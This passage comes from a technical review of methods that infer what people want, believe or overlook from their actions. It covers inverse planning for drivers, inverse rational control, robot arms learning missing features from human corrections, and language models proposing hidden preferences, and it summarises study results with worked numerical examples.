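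One likely reason is that a driver with a bonus for ice still knows that ice is slippery. She enjoys driving on it but plans for the chance of sliding into something, so she chooses her patches carefully. A driver who has left the ice out of her plan doesn't allow for sliding.

The researchers looked for a scene in which IRL would fail, so their result shows that failure is possible, but not how common it is. The result also depends on the limited form of reward they allowed. The reward log π(a | s) that Rawat and Rust describe would match how often the driver takes each action in each state, but it would stop matching once someone pointed out the ice.

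### Scenes from real roads

Banerjee and colleagues then used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They picked scenes in which one car interacts closely with others, for instance by merging onto a highway, changing lanes or giving way. A simulator called GPUDrive replayed the other vehicles' recorded movements, while a neural network already trained to drive controlled the chosen car.

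To simulate inattention, the researchers hid vehicles from the network. In one highway scene, the network overtook a slower vehicle when all the traffic was visible, and did nearly the same when only that vehicle was visible. When only a vehicle behind was visible, the network drove straight towards its destination and crashed.

The habits in this test concern how vehicles move relative to the driver. One weight depends on how far a vehicle lies from the direction she is heading, another on how much its heading differs from hers, and a third on whether it is coming closer or moving away. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different sets of weights. Each driver made eight nine-second trips in each of the ten scenes, for a total of 80 trips, or 12 minutes of driving. The method recovered all three weights reliably.

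Banerjee and colleagues also varied the amount of data from 1.5 to 75 minutes, and found that the estimates stopped improving much after about 12 minutes. That is encouragingly short, but the data came from close interactions in scenes chosen for them. Twelve minutes on an empty road would reveal much less about what a driver overlooks, and a real driver never meets exactly the same traffic eight times.

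### The number of construals

In the Waymo scenes, every simulated driver had exactly one other vehicle in mind. Without this restriction, n objects would allow 2ⁿ possible construals, so a scene with 15 vehicles would have 32,768.

The method has to estimate the value of every construal by simulating a driver who plans with it. The ten Waymo scenes had 166 construals with a single vehicle, and running 40 simulated trips for each took an hour in total on one graphics processor. There are at least a million possible selections of those vehicles, and simulating them all at the same speed would take more than eight months. Banerjee and colleagues note that they could run only part of this work in parallel and that better software would be much faster, but each additional vehicle in a scene still doubles the work.

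A partial solution is to limit how many objects a driver can have in mind. With 15 vehicles, only 121 construals contain two or fewer vehicles. The limit is reasonable if people really do plan with few details, but it excludes a driver who is watching three cars while she merges.

The researchers also avoided a lot of computation by using a single network for all construals instead of working out a new driving policy for each selection of vehicles. Once they had computed the values of the construals, they could estimate one driver's weights in about three and a half minutes on a laptop. Computing the values takes the most time, but they depend on the scenes and not on the driver, so an assistant could in principle compute them once for a common type of junction and use them for many people.

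### An earlier method for wrong assumptions

A person may have all the right objects in mind and still misunderstand a task because they are wrong about how those objects behave. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) developed a method for such cases in *Inverse Rational Control*. They assume that an animal or person acts rationally on a possibly mistaken model of the world, and they infer the mistakes and the rewards together.

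Their example is a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box gives an unreliable clue about whether it contains any. Food is worth 1 point, pressing a button to open a box costs 0.3, and going from one box to the other costs 0.4. The animal cannot see the food, so it acts on a belief, which is the probability it gives to each box being full. If food appears with probability a and disappears with probability d at each step, and the animal ignores the colours, its belief p changes to

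p′ = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)a

For the first box, the true values are a = 0.15 and d = 0.05, but the animal assumes 0.2 and 0.1. Three steps after it empties the box, the chance of finding food there is 37 per cent, while the animal puts it at 44 per cent. An observer who assumed that the animal knew the true values might underestimate how much it dislikes pressing the button.

From 5,000 time steps of behaviour, Wu and colleagues approximately recovered the animal's assumptions and the penalties it attached to actions. The estimated animal was more optimistic about food than the original and attached a larger penalty to pressing the button. These errors partly cancel out. An animal that thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of food and loses 0.36 points by pressing expects to gain 0.14 points, and so does one that thinks the chance is 44 per cent and loses 0.30. A simulated animal with the estimated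 values behaved much like the original, with similar waiting times and mix of actions. A good match in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an observer has separated beliefs from rewards correctly, even when the underlying model is right. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the errors.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to smooth movement. The simulated subject steers towards a "firefly" that lights up briefly and then vanishes, and must judge its own position from how the ground seems to move past. The observer knows where the subject is but not what it perceives, so the method averages over many possible perceptions. As in the Waymo test, a single trained network takes the subject's assumptions as an input, so the researchers did not need to train a new network for each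 candidate set. The method recovered the simulated subject's assumptions and costs accurately.

Researchers using inverse rational control normally assume that the subject knows which variables matter. The animal in Wu and colleagues' example knows that there are two boxes and that food comes and goes, and is wrong only about the numbers. The researchers suggest that the method could also detect mistakes about structure, such as a superstition that the two boxes fill together. But the observer would first have to include that superstition among the candidate beliefs.

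### What recovery from a simulator proves

In all these studies, researchers used the same model to generate the behaviour and to interpret it. Recovering the right values shows that the calculation works and that the amount of data and range of situations provide enough information to estimate them. A method that fails on its own simulated drivers is unlikely to work on real ones. As the trouble with parked cars shows, researchers can also learn before recruiting anyone which habits they cannot estimate.

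However, recovery cannot show that people behave like the model. A reviewer of Kwon and colleagues' paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS called recovery from synthetic data "a necessary first step, but not a sufficient one". Kwon and colleagues describe testing on simulated agents as a check to make before studying real animals, for which nobody knows the right answer.

The notched mazes show how a method can pass this check and still be wrong. A walker who prefers pink may see the notches but dislike using them, as with the commuter's gate. The joint method would infer her favourite goal correctly but conclude with great confidence that she had not noticed the notches. Rane and colleagues' simulation could not have exposed this error because none of its four walkers disliked notches.

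Banerjee and colleagues' method makes several assumptions that real drivers may not satisfy. It takes the driver's rewards as known, so a driver who does not mind a small risk would look inattentive. Banerjee and colleagues say that future work could infer rewards and attention together, as Rane and colleagues do on a small scale. The method also assumes that the driver keeps one construal for the whole trip, but a real driver may be halfway through a lane change when she notices a car. The just-in-time model of planning conflicts with this assumption even before the trip begins, because it has people adding obstacles to their construal as they think through a route.

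The observer also has to list the possible habits in advance. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that attention spreads to neighbouring objects in mazes. None of the weights in the driving tests describes this spread, so the method would have to attribute its effects to the habits it does include. Finally, the observer in the Waymo test had an exact model of how the simulated driver would steer with any given vehicle in mind, because both used the same network. A human driver with the same vehicle in mind might brake earlier or leave a wider gap than the network would.

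Researchers could relax these assumptions one at a time in simulation. For example, they could generate trips with the just-in-time model and estimate the drivers' habits from them with attention-aware inverse planning. If the estimated habits still predicted what the drivers would overlook in new scenes, the method would not depend on having the right theory of planning.

### Tests on people and animals

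Inverse rational control is the method that has been applied most extensively to real subjects. *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) applied it to monkeys that used a joystick to reach a target that had vanished. *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task with 14 autistic people and 25 people without autism. The autistic participants took more curved paths and accelerated faster at the start.

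The fitted models reproduced the behaviour of both groups. On any single measure, such as the perceived effort of turning, the difference between the groups was small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. Combining all the measures separated the groups better, and the most important measure in the combination was how strongly participants believed the joystick turned them. This fits the food-box results, where errors in one estimate could offset errors in another. But the sample was small for combining so many measures, and the paper does not report whether the same combination would separate new participants. The researchers also could not check the inferred beliefs against the true ones, as they could with a simulated subject.

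*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* describes a related method for tasks in which people follow a target with a computer mouse. The method estimates how accurately they see, how much effort they are willing to put in, and any differences between their understanding of the task and how the experiment works.

Experimenters can sometimes know the right answer for real people by telling them which objective to pursue. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, researchers instructed human participants to pursue one of two objectives while balancing a virtual object. They had used simulations to identify movement features that would distinguish the objectives, and they could infer from these features which instruction a person had received. They then applied the same analysis to monkeys, which cannot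 follow such instructions.

That study concerned people's objectives, but the same design would suit construals. There appears to be no published test of Rane and colleagues' joint method on real walkers, or of attention-aware inverse planning on real drivers, although Banerjee and colleagues call validation on human behaviour an important next step. The notched mazes would be convenient for a first test because Ho, Cohen and Griffiths have already shown that training affects whether people use the notches. An experimenter could train half the participants to use the notches, offer a bonus for reaching one of the two goals, and give the joint method only the participants' routes. The method would then have to infer which goal carried the bonus and which participants had been trained, using routes from people who, unlike simulated agents, plan in their own way.

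## Studies with real users whose features the system lacks

The simulated walkers and drivers left out parts of the task that the observer represented. Real users often care about something for which the system has no feature, such as the commuter's friend who works at the platform café. Robotics researchers face this problem when people correct a robot by hand, because designers cannot list everything a user might care about. They have studied it with small groups of people, often using a robot arm that carries a cup.

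### How a missing feature changes the wrong weight

Suppose that the arm's software knows one feature, Φ, which is the height of the cup above the table added up over the whole path. The software chooses the path with the lowest cost, θΦ, plus a small cost for long detours. A positive weight θ therefore keeps the cup low, and a negative one keeps it high. When someone pushes the arm, the software works out what path the push implies and updates the weight:

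θ′ = θ − α (Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

The step size α controls how much a single push can change the weight. If the user presses the arm down, Φ falls and the weight rises, so the arm carries the cup lower from then on.

Suppose she wants the cup upright, but the software has no feature for tilt. Let θ, the weight on height, start at 0, with α = 0.1 and a planned path whose total height is 10. She twists the cup straight and accidentally lowers the arm, reducing the total height to 8. The new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (8 − 10) = 0.2, so the arm now carries the cup low and still tilted. She straightens it again and lifts the arm back up, adding 3 to the total height. The weight becomes −0.1, and the arm now carries the cup too high. She wanted to correct the tilt both times, but the software could only record her corrections as preferences about height.

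*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on a real robot arm with seven joints. When someone tried to keep the cup upright, the standard update changed the weight on distance from the table, and the arm's path began to oscillate. Keeping a probability for every possible weight, instead of one best estimate, does not solve the problem, because the probabilities show which weight fits best but not whether any weight fits well.

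### Detecting that a feature is missing

In softmax choice, the number β describes how reliably a person picks better actions. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues' solution is to estimate it together with the weights. If a person's behaviour looks nearly random whatever weights the software tries, the estimate of β will be low, which suggests that she is pursuing something the software does not represent.

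A correction has to be interpreted while the arm is moving, so for corrections they use a quick approximation. It compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of joints, and λ is how much people dislike effort. Suppose k = 7 and λ = 1. Someone who wants the cup lower might press down with a strength of 1.1 when 1 would have been enough, which gives β̂ ≈ 17. Someone who twists the cup upright might use a strength of 5 and lower it only as much as a downward push of 1 would, which gives β̂ ≈ 0.15. The twist is a very inefficient way to lower the cup, so it was probably meant for something else.

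The software then converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a known feature, and multiplies the update by that probability. If the probability is 0.1, the first twist in the example moves the weight to 0.02 instead of 0.2. To calibrate the conversion, the researchers asked 12 people to correct particular features and calculated β̂ with and without those features in the software's list. β̂ was significantly higher when the list included the feature being corrected.

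Another 12 people then used the complete system. The arm carried a cup too high in some tasks and at the wrong angle in others, and the software had the relevant feature in only half of them. When the feature was missing, estimating β left the arm's behaviour closer to what participants were trying to teach, and the weights changed less along the way. When the feature was present, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they did not rate the arm as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is not surprising, since the method only stops the software from learning the wrong thing and leaves the cup tilted.

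Demonstrations in which 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to the table showed how detection can fail. The software had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When participants avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β and the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the software had no feature for, β was low for every combination of weights. From a different starting position, however, some of the paths that avoided the person also stayed clear of the laptop, so the software inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop.

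The opposite error also occurred. The software measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance along the whole path, so the ideal path dropped straight to the table and then moved along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually because their idea of "close to the table" differed from the software's measure. A single such demonstration therefore looked poorly explained, even though the feature was on the list. The right feature was clearly identifiable only from the 12 demonstrations together.

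A low β therefore shows that something is wrong with the model, but not what. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose. The method would probably also give a low β for a driver who has overlooked a patch of ice that the system does represent. Adding features does not solve the problem, because the more features the software has, the more likely it is that some combination will fit any one push. The software then needs more varied evidence to tell that none of the combinations is right.

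### Teaching the robot a new feature

Once the software has detected a missing feature, it can ask the person to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the user guide the robot arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, a movement they call a feature trace. To teach the arm about a laptop, the user starts with the cup right above the laptop and moves it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance.

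The software trains a small neural network φ to give each position s a value between 0 and 1. It assumes that the value falls along every trace, allowing for some error:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Each pair of positions on a trace gives one comparison. The software also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. Ten traces with 39 positions each therefore give 7,500 comparisons, a lot of training data for ten movements. Once the network is trained, the software uses the push it could not explain earlier to set the weight of the new feature.

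A demonstration of the whole task is less informative about any single feature than a trace is, because it mixes together what matters to the person and how much. It also contains few bad positions. A trace that teaches a robot to keep coffee away from a laptop starts with the coffee directly above the laptop, a position that someone trying to protect the laptop would avoid in a demonstration.

In tests by an expert on a real robot arm, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward than one a neural network learned from full demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. But training on the arm's positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because the two were correlated, so the researchers trained on only one or the other, depending on the feature. They could do this because they knew which feature they were teaching.

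In the user study, 12 people used a cursor to move a simulated robot arm because the pandemic prevented tests on the real one. Each gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, distance from a laptop, and distance from a person, with more room needed in front of the person than at the side. The participants' features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference from the expert's was not statistically significant, but Bobu and colleagues rightly point out that this does not mean the two are equally good. The participants' features, combined with an expert's corrections, also led to better rewards than the expert's full demonstrations did.

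Everyone in the study had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The method is meant for someone who has just corrected a robot by pushing it, for her own reasons, and now has to work out how to demonstrate those reasons. Bobu and colleagues say that the method still needs testing with such users, and that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to show by moving an arm. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to cases where there is no initial correction. The person first teaches each feature separately and then demonstrates how to combine them, so she has to know what all the features are at the start.

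### Asking which movements look alike

People cannot always break down what they care about into features. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore give the user the simpler task of watching three movements of a robot arm and picking the two most alike. If she pairs two movements that take quite different paths but both stay low and away from the laptop, her answer suggests that height and distance from the laptop matter to her and the exact path does not. Nosofsky similarly inferred how people perceive items from the ones they confuse.

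A neural network places each movement at a point in an abstract space. Training penalises it unless the two similar movements, A and P, are closer together than A is to the odd one out, N, by at least a margin m:

penalty = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m, 0)

If the similar pair is 5 apart, the odd one out is 2 away and the margin is 1, the penalty is 4. Training moves the points to shrink the penalty. The software then uses this space to learn each person's reward from their choices between pairs of movements. The aim is to separate what people notice from what they want. Someone who wants the cup near the laptop and someone who wants it far away should give the same similarity answers.

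In simulation, where the researchers knew the four true features, 1,000 similarity questions produced a better representation than any alternative. On a realistic arm, the method did no better than an untrained network when it had only 100 questions. Training a representation on people's preferences instead was often worse than not training it at all, possibly because the network learned features that merely correlated with those preferences.

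Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each about a simulated arm. The researchers trained one shared representation on all the answers, and it was about twice as good as an untrained network at predicting the true features. Each participant also answered 100 questions about a preference the researchers assigned, such as keeping the cup high because there was smoke in the kitchen. The shared representation also helped predict these answers, but much less than it had in simulation.

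Bobu and colleagues also trained the representation on nine people's similarity answers and used it to learn the tenth person's preferences. This worked about as well as including that person's answers in the training. The result would be useful for a robot that has to serve new users, but all the participants had been told beforehand that the two features of interest were distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers write that they had almost "engineered" participants' internal representation. The experiment shows that people can convey features they have just learned about, but it didn't test how far people agree when nobody tells them what to look for.

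Some participants also found it hard to choose when one pair of movements matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. They had to decide which feature mattered more, which partly depends on their preferences. Similarity answers may therefore separate features from preferences less cleanly than the method assumes.

### Learning what matters in a video

The arm in these studies worked from exact coordinates of its joints and the objects around it. A robot with a camera instead receives images, in which almost anything could be a feature. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, start from a neural network that already recognises objects in pictures and adjust it with rankings of videos. The network's output gives a measure of how different two videos are, and the robot earns more reward the more closely its own video matches one the person likes.

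If a person ranks video i above j and j above k, the method assumes that i is more like j than like k. This treats a preference as a judgement of similarity, but her ranking may not reflect which videos she finds similar. She might rank j second because the robot was slow and k third because the robot was slightly slower and also crossed a forbidden zone, or she might like i and j for different reasons. The method learns what matters for one preference, whereas the similarity questions were meant to find features that many preferences could share.

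The rankings in the 2023 paper came from a simulated person. An extended version, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reports that with 150 rankings, a simulated arm learned to push objects together to a goal about 70 per cent of the time. Rewards from other methods produced success rates of around 10 per cent or less after the same amount of training. With 25 rankings, the success rate was still about 45 per cent. After the adjustment, the network responded mainly to the objects and the goal area, while a network trained to predict reward directly from the same rankings responded to the arm and the background.

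The extended version also tests real rankings on a real arm. The user wanted the arm to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by the edge, and pick up a fork by the handle before placing it gently in a bowl. For each task, the arm had already learned from 100 demonstrations that included good and bad ways of doing it. The user gave 20 preference rankings of videos of the arm's attempts. The software learned a reward from these rankings, used it to produce 200 more rankings, and trained the arm on those. The table shows how often the arm behaved as the user wanted in 15 trials.

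| Task | Before training | Direct reward prediction, 20 rankings | Direct reward prediction, 60 rankings | Adjusted visual network, 20 rankings | 100 rankings labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With so few trials, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts. The advantage over direct reward prediction from the same 20 rankings is much larger, between 0.3 and 0.5 in every task. Needing only 20 rankings matters in practice, because collecting 200 for one task took the researchers about a day. The paper does not report how many people gave the rankings, so it provides little evidence about how well the method handles differences between users.

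### How players think a lander moves

In all these studies, the system lacked something the person had in mind. Reddy and colleagues studied people whose own picture of the task was wrong, and inferred the error from ordinary play. Twelve participants tried to land a spacecraft between two flags in the video game *Lunar Lander*, using a main engine and two side thrusters. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity.

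The researchers knew what the players wanted, so they held the reward R fixed and looked for the transition function T̃ that made the players' actions most probable under softmax choice. They allowed T̃ to differ from the real game in up to seven settings, including engine power and game speed. The best fit was a game slower than the real one.

Even with a known reward, more than one T̃ may fit a player's actions. If the flags were always in the same place, a player who believed that every button takes the lander straight to them might press the same buttons as one with a sensible understanding of the thrusters. The game had nine landing sites, and requiring a single T̃ to explain play at all of them helps to exclude such solutions. The researchers found that estimating the reward as well usually made it too hard to learn the right T̃. In a simulated grid world, estimating both at once did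 much worse than first learning T̃ from tasks with known rewards and then using it to infer new ones.

The software then used T̃ to help the players. When a player pressed a button, it worked out where she expected the lander to go and chose the action that would really take it closest to there:

action = argminₐ KL(T̃(· | s, a_player) ‖ T(· | s, a))

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. If a player fires the engine expecting to hover, but the lander would keep falling, the software searches for an action that comes closer to hovering. The search does not require information about which site she is aiming for.

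With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also switched between actions 84 times a minute instead of 18. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "I didn't crash" rose from 1.17 to 3.00, still below the midpoint.

Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the inferred T̃ is accurate, since they cannot observe players' beliefs directly. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the lander moved 30 per cent more slowly with assistance, and a slower lander would be easier for anyone to control, whatever they believed about gravity. The study compared assistance only with no assistance, so it cannot rule this out. Players might also understand the physics but react too late, which could look much like believing that the game is slow. Comparing the assistance with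 software that slows every player's lander by the same amount would help to separate these explanations.

### What people did anyway and what researchers asked them for

Only the lander players' button presses and the pushes on the robot arm resemble what an assistant would see in ordinary use. Even in these studies, the researchers set the goals: the lander players knew where to land, and the people correcting the arm had first watched the path they were supposed to teach. The researchers inferred a few settings of a known physics model from the button presses, and used the pushes to detect that a feature was missing. To learn what the missing feature was, they had to ask people for traces, similarity judgements or rankings.

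*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 100 papers, concludes that this is a general trade-off. A more structured representation can match a person's better, but it always takes more human effort to build. Someone has to construct and extend an explicit list of features. A network that learns directly from raw observations needs no list, but it needs many more demonstrations to avoid picking up irrelevant features. Some researchers now hope to save effort by having a language model guess which features matter.

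The later studies support the earlier idea that a system learns more from a limited amount of human input if some of it is about the representation itself. Feature traces did better than full demonstrations, similarity questions did better than preferences alone in simulation, and the adjusted visual network did better than direct reward prediction. The comparisons used different tasks and measures, and several researchers worked on more than one study, so the studies are not independent replications. The later papers also identify limits of the earlier methods. *SIRL* addresses the difficulty of teaching features one by one, and Tian and colleagues note that both traces and similarity questions had been used only with ready-made features or low-dimensional data such as positions.

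### Learning from 110 million trips

Google Maps shows how far a system can get without asking people for extra input or modelling what they overlook. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the model mentioned earlier, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. According to Rawat and Rust, drivers' choices reflected trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model has 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published real-world use of IRL.

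The main obstacle was computation. IRL has to repeatedly work out which routes people would take under the current reward estimate, and the road network has hundreds of millions of states. Assuming that everyone takes the single best route is fast, while giving every option a probability is slower but more robust. The researchers combined the two approaches in a method whose adjustable planning horizon sets the balance between speed and robustness. They also compressed the map and divided the work by region.

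Leaving out drivers' construals works at least when the system has an enormous number of trips and the roads stay much the same. Pooling the trips also reduces the effect of individual oversights, since a driver who has never noticed a side street hardly affects the estimate if thousands of others use it. A home assistant can't pool data this way because it has to learn one person's wishes from a few corrections.

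Pooling doesn't help when most drivers have overlooked the same road. The fitted reward would make the road look unattractive, and the app would keep sending people another way. We can't tell from better routes overall how often this happens, or how much it would help to model what drivers overlook. A navigation app could test this by recommending such a road to some drivers and checking whether they kept using it on later trips. This would help separate ignorance from dislike, as telling the commuter about the gate does.

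## Tests of language models that guess what matters to a person

A user can teach a robot a feature it lacks, but she has to provide traces, similarity judgements or rankings. A language model might save her this work because it has learned from text what people care about. If she steers a cup around a laptop, the model can suggest that she is protecting electronics, even if no engineer put electronics on the robot's list of features. In Bayesian terms, the model supplies a set of possible explanations and a prior over them, but her actions are still needed to determine which explanation is right.

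### Explaining why two demonstrations differ

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose a robot's state abstraction, a description of a situation that keeps only some features. Software first turns the scene into a list of objects and their properties. The language model then picks the ones that matter for an instruction such as "throw away the can", and the robot learns from demonstrations in which only those remain visible. The method can fail because people do not mention everything they care about. If the user also wants the robot to keep away from electronics without saying so, the model may leave out a drill lying on the floor, and the robot cannot learn to avoid it.

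Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, look for the unstated reason in pairs of demonstrations. Suppose the user steers a robot straight across a shirt in one demonstration and around a drill in another, with the same instruction both times. The method has four steps:

1. The software checks whether the two paths differ by more than a set amount although the reduced scenes are the same. If so, the instruction does not explain the difference.
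2. GPT-4 receives a description of both starting scenes, the instruction, and the information that the behaviour differed. It proposes hidden reasons, such as "avoid electronics", and gives each a probability.
3. If one reason stands out, the software adopts it. If the probabilities are too even, the robot asks the user.
4. GPT-4 goes through the features again with this reason in mind and decides which to keep.

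The software measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible reasons by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, and the robot asks the user when H is above 1. With natural logarithms, three reasons with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, so the robot goes ahead with the first, while three equally likely reasons have an entropy of 1.10, so it asks.

The resulting list of features resembles a construal, and Peng and colleagues treat demonstrations as evidence of how the user sees the task. But the method cannot determine why a feature is missing. A user who walks the robot across a shirt may not care about the shirt, or she may not have noticed it.

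### What GPT-4 achieved

These results date from the GPT-4 era, and much stronger models have appeared since. In simulation, Peng and colleagues tested nine combinations of a tabletop task and a hidden preference, such as picking only ripe tomatoes or sweeping food around a hot stove. The robot learned from 20 demonstrations of each, which covered only some of the relevant objects. Their method tended to do better than plain imitation and language-guided abstraction without preferences, but the advantage was statistically significant in only four of the nine combinations. The researchers had also chosen preferences that most people share, so GPT-4 could often guess them from the scene.

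A study with 12 people covered more personal preferences, such as a favourite food. GPT-4's probabilities were more even for these than for the common preferences, as they should be for the robot to know when to ask. Participants found describing a preference in a sentence much less frustrating than picking the relevant features from a list. Robots trained with their answers did better than robots that relied on GPT-4's guess. However, participants gave no demonstrations, so the study shows the benefit of asking people but provides little evidence about interpreting their actions.

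The researchers also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After demonstrations in which it avoided a drill but walked across a shirt, Spot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers. Most failures came from the captioning software, which sometimes detected an object but described it badly.

### Giving the model the path or a correction

GPT-4 was told that the user's behaviour had changed but not what she had done. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model the demonstrated path. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and an instruction such as "Stay away" leaves out what to stay away from. GPT-5 compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one and suggests which object explains the difference. GPT-4o then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant.

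The robot does not simply delete the other numbers. During training, it changes each supposedly irrelevant number at random and pays a penalty if the predicted reward r changes too:

loss = IRL loss + λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is 1 if GPT-4o marked number j as relevant and 0 otherwise, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the scene with number j changed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, demonstrations that clearly depend on it can still outweigh the penalty. Deleting the numbers marked as irrelevant worked poorly with GPT-4o's imperfect marks.

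In simulations with clear instructions, a method that used language only as an extra input needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. With vague instructions, GPT-5's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. The researchers balanced the cases so that "Stay away" could refer to any of three objects and "Table" could mean staying near the table or away from it. A model that ignored the path and always read the same words the same way would have been right about 42 per cent of the time with one guess. GPT-5 was therefore using the person's actions, although it had only three objects to choose from.

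Clarifying the instruction also made GPT-4o's marks more precise. Of the numbers it marked as relevant, 53 per cent really were with vague instructions, 71 per cent after clarification, and 79 per cent with instructions that were clear from the start. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, acting on the learned reward lost 45 per cent less than acting on the reward learned by the method that used language only as an input.

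*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that demonstrations carry too little information about features, so its method takes the features from what people say instead. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds a feature for the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics and removes an irrelevant feature for a wooden bowl. Demonstrations then determine only how much each feature matters. In seven simple navigation scenarios, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while a method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59.

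Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated the new method significantly higher than the one that only adds features, including on how well it understood their intent. However, the researchers had told them which preference to teach. The language model was still GPT-4o, so the results may understate what the best models of late 2026 could do.

### Writing a model of the person

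A language model can also write a model of the person while a separate program does the inference. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a written description of a situation and a series of pictures of someone moving through it. A small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, translates the description into code that specifies the objects, what each action does, and the goals or beliefs the person might have. An inverse planning program then calculates which goals or beliefs best explain the person's moves.

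In one task, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck, and observers judge which truck he likes and where he thinks the trucks are. The system's answers correlated with people's at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires, compared with 0.52 and 0.45 for OpenAI's o3, a much larger model that answered directly. The planning program was essential, because the correlations dropped to 0.03 and 0.19 when Gemini wrote the same code but estimated the answers itself. These figures measure agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about what the student believes and wants.

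The system also adapts to new rules. In a maze with locked doors, people changed their minds about which gem a player wanted when they learned a key could open several doors. The system made the same change, while the models that answered directly did not. But the system assumes the player also knows the rule. If the player thought each key worked only once, the system would have to attribute her longer route to her goal.

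In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) represent behaviour as programs, without modelling mental states. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write short Python programs, such as "patrol clockwise", that could have produced the behaviour so far. It then weights the programs by how well they predict each action. For example, if there are six possible actions and ROTE allows a 10 per cent chance of error, the action a program predicts has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others has a probability of 0.02. An action that only one of two programs predicts therefore favours that program by 45 to 1.

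In a grid world, ROTE predicted people's next moves about as accurately as other people did. It did better than people on some repetitive patterns and worse on goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. For the commuter, ROTE might write "walk to the platform café and buy coffee". This program would predict her mornings well, but ROTE would write the same one whether she had overlooked the gate or disliked it. Jha and colleagues suggest that such programs could count as beliefs if a belief is a disposition to act, but they have not tested whether the programs match how people reason about minds.

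Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to make the inference in one step, without anyone having to label what the people in the training data were thinking. The model proposes several mental states mᵢ with probabilities qᵢ, and training rewards it for

Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

A planner or another language model estimates how likely a person with each mental state would be to take the actions. The last term, again entropy, discourages the model from settling on one explanation too early. For a given set of proposals, this reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule.

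In a simulated household, an assistant using MindZero helped a simulated person finish 19.1 per cent faster. The speedup was 2.3 per cent with the same small model without MindZero's training, 9.4 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 17.7 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash. In a study with 12 real people, the speedup was 19.7 per cent with MindZero and 23.4 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash, a difference that was not statistically significant. The assistant inferred only goals in these tests. Zhang and colleagues tested the inference of beliefs separately, with questions about someone searching for an object.

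| System | What it infers from actions | What it takes as given | Does it infer a construal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Goals, beliefs, rewards and the costs of actions | Objects and rules from the written description | No |
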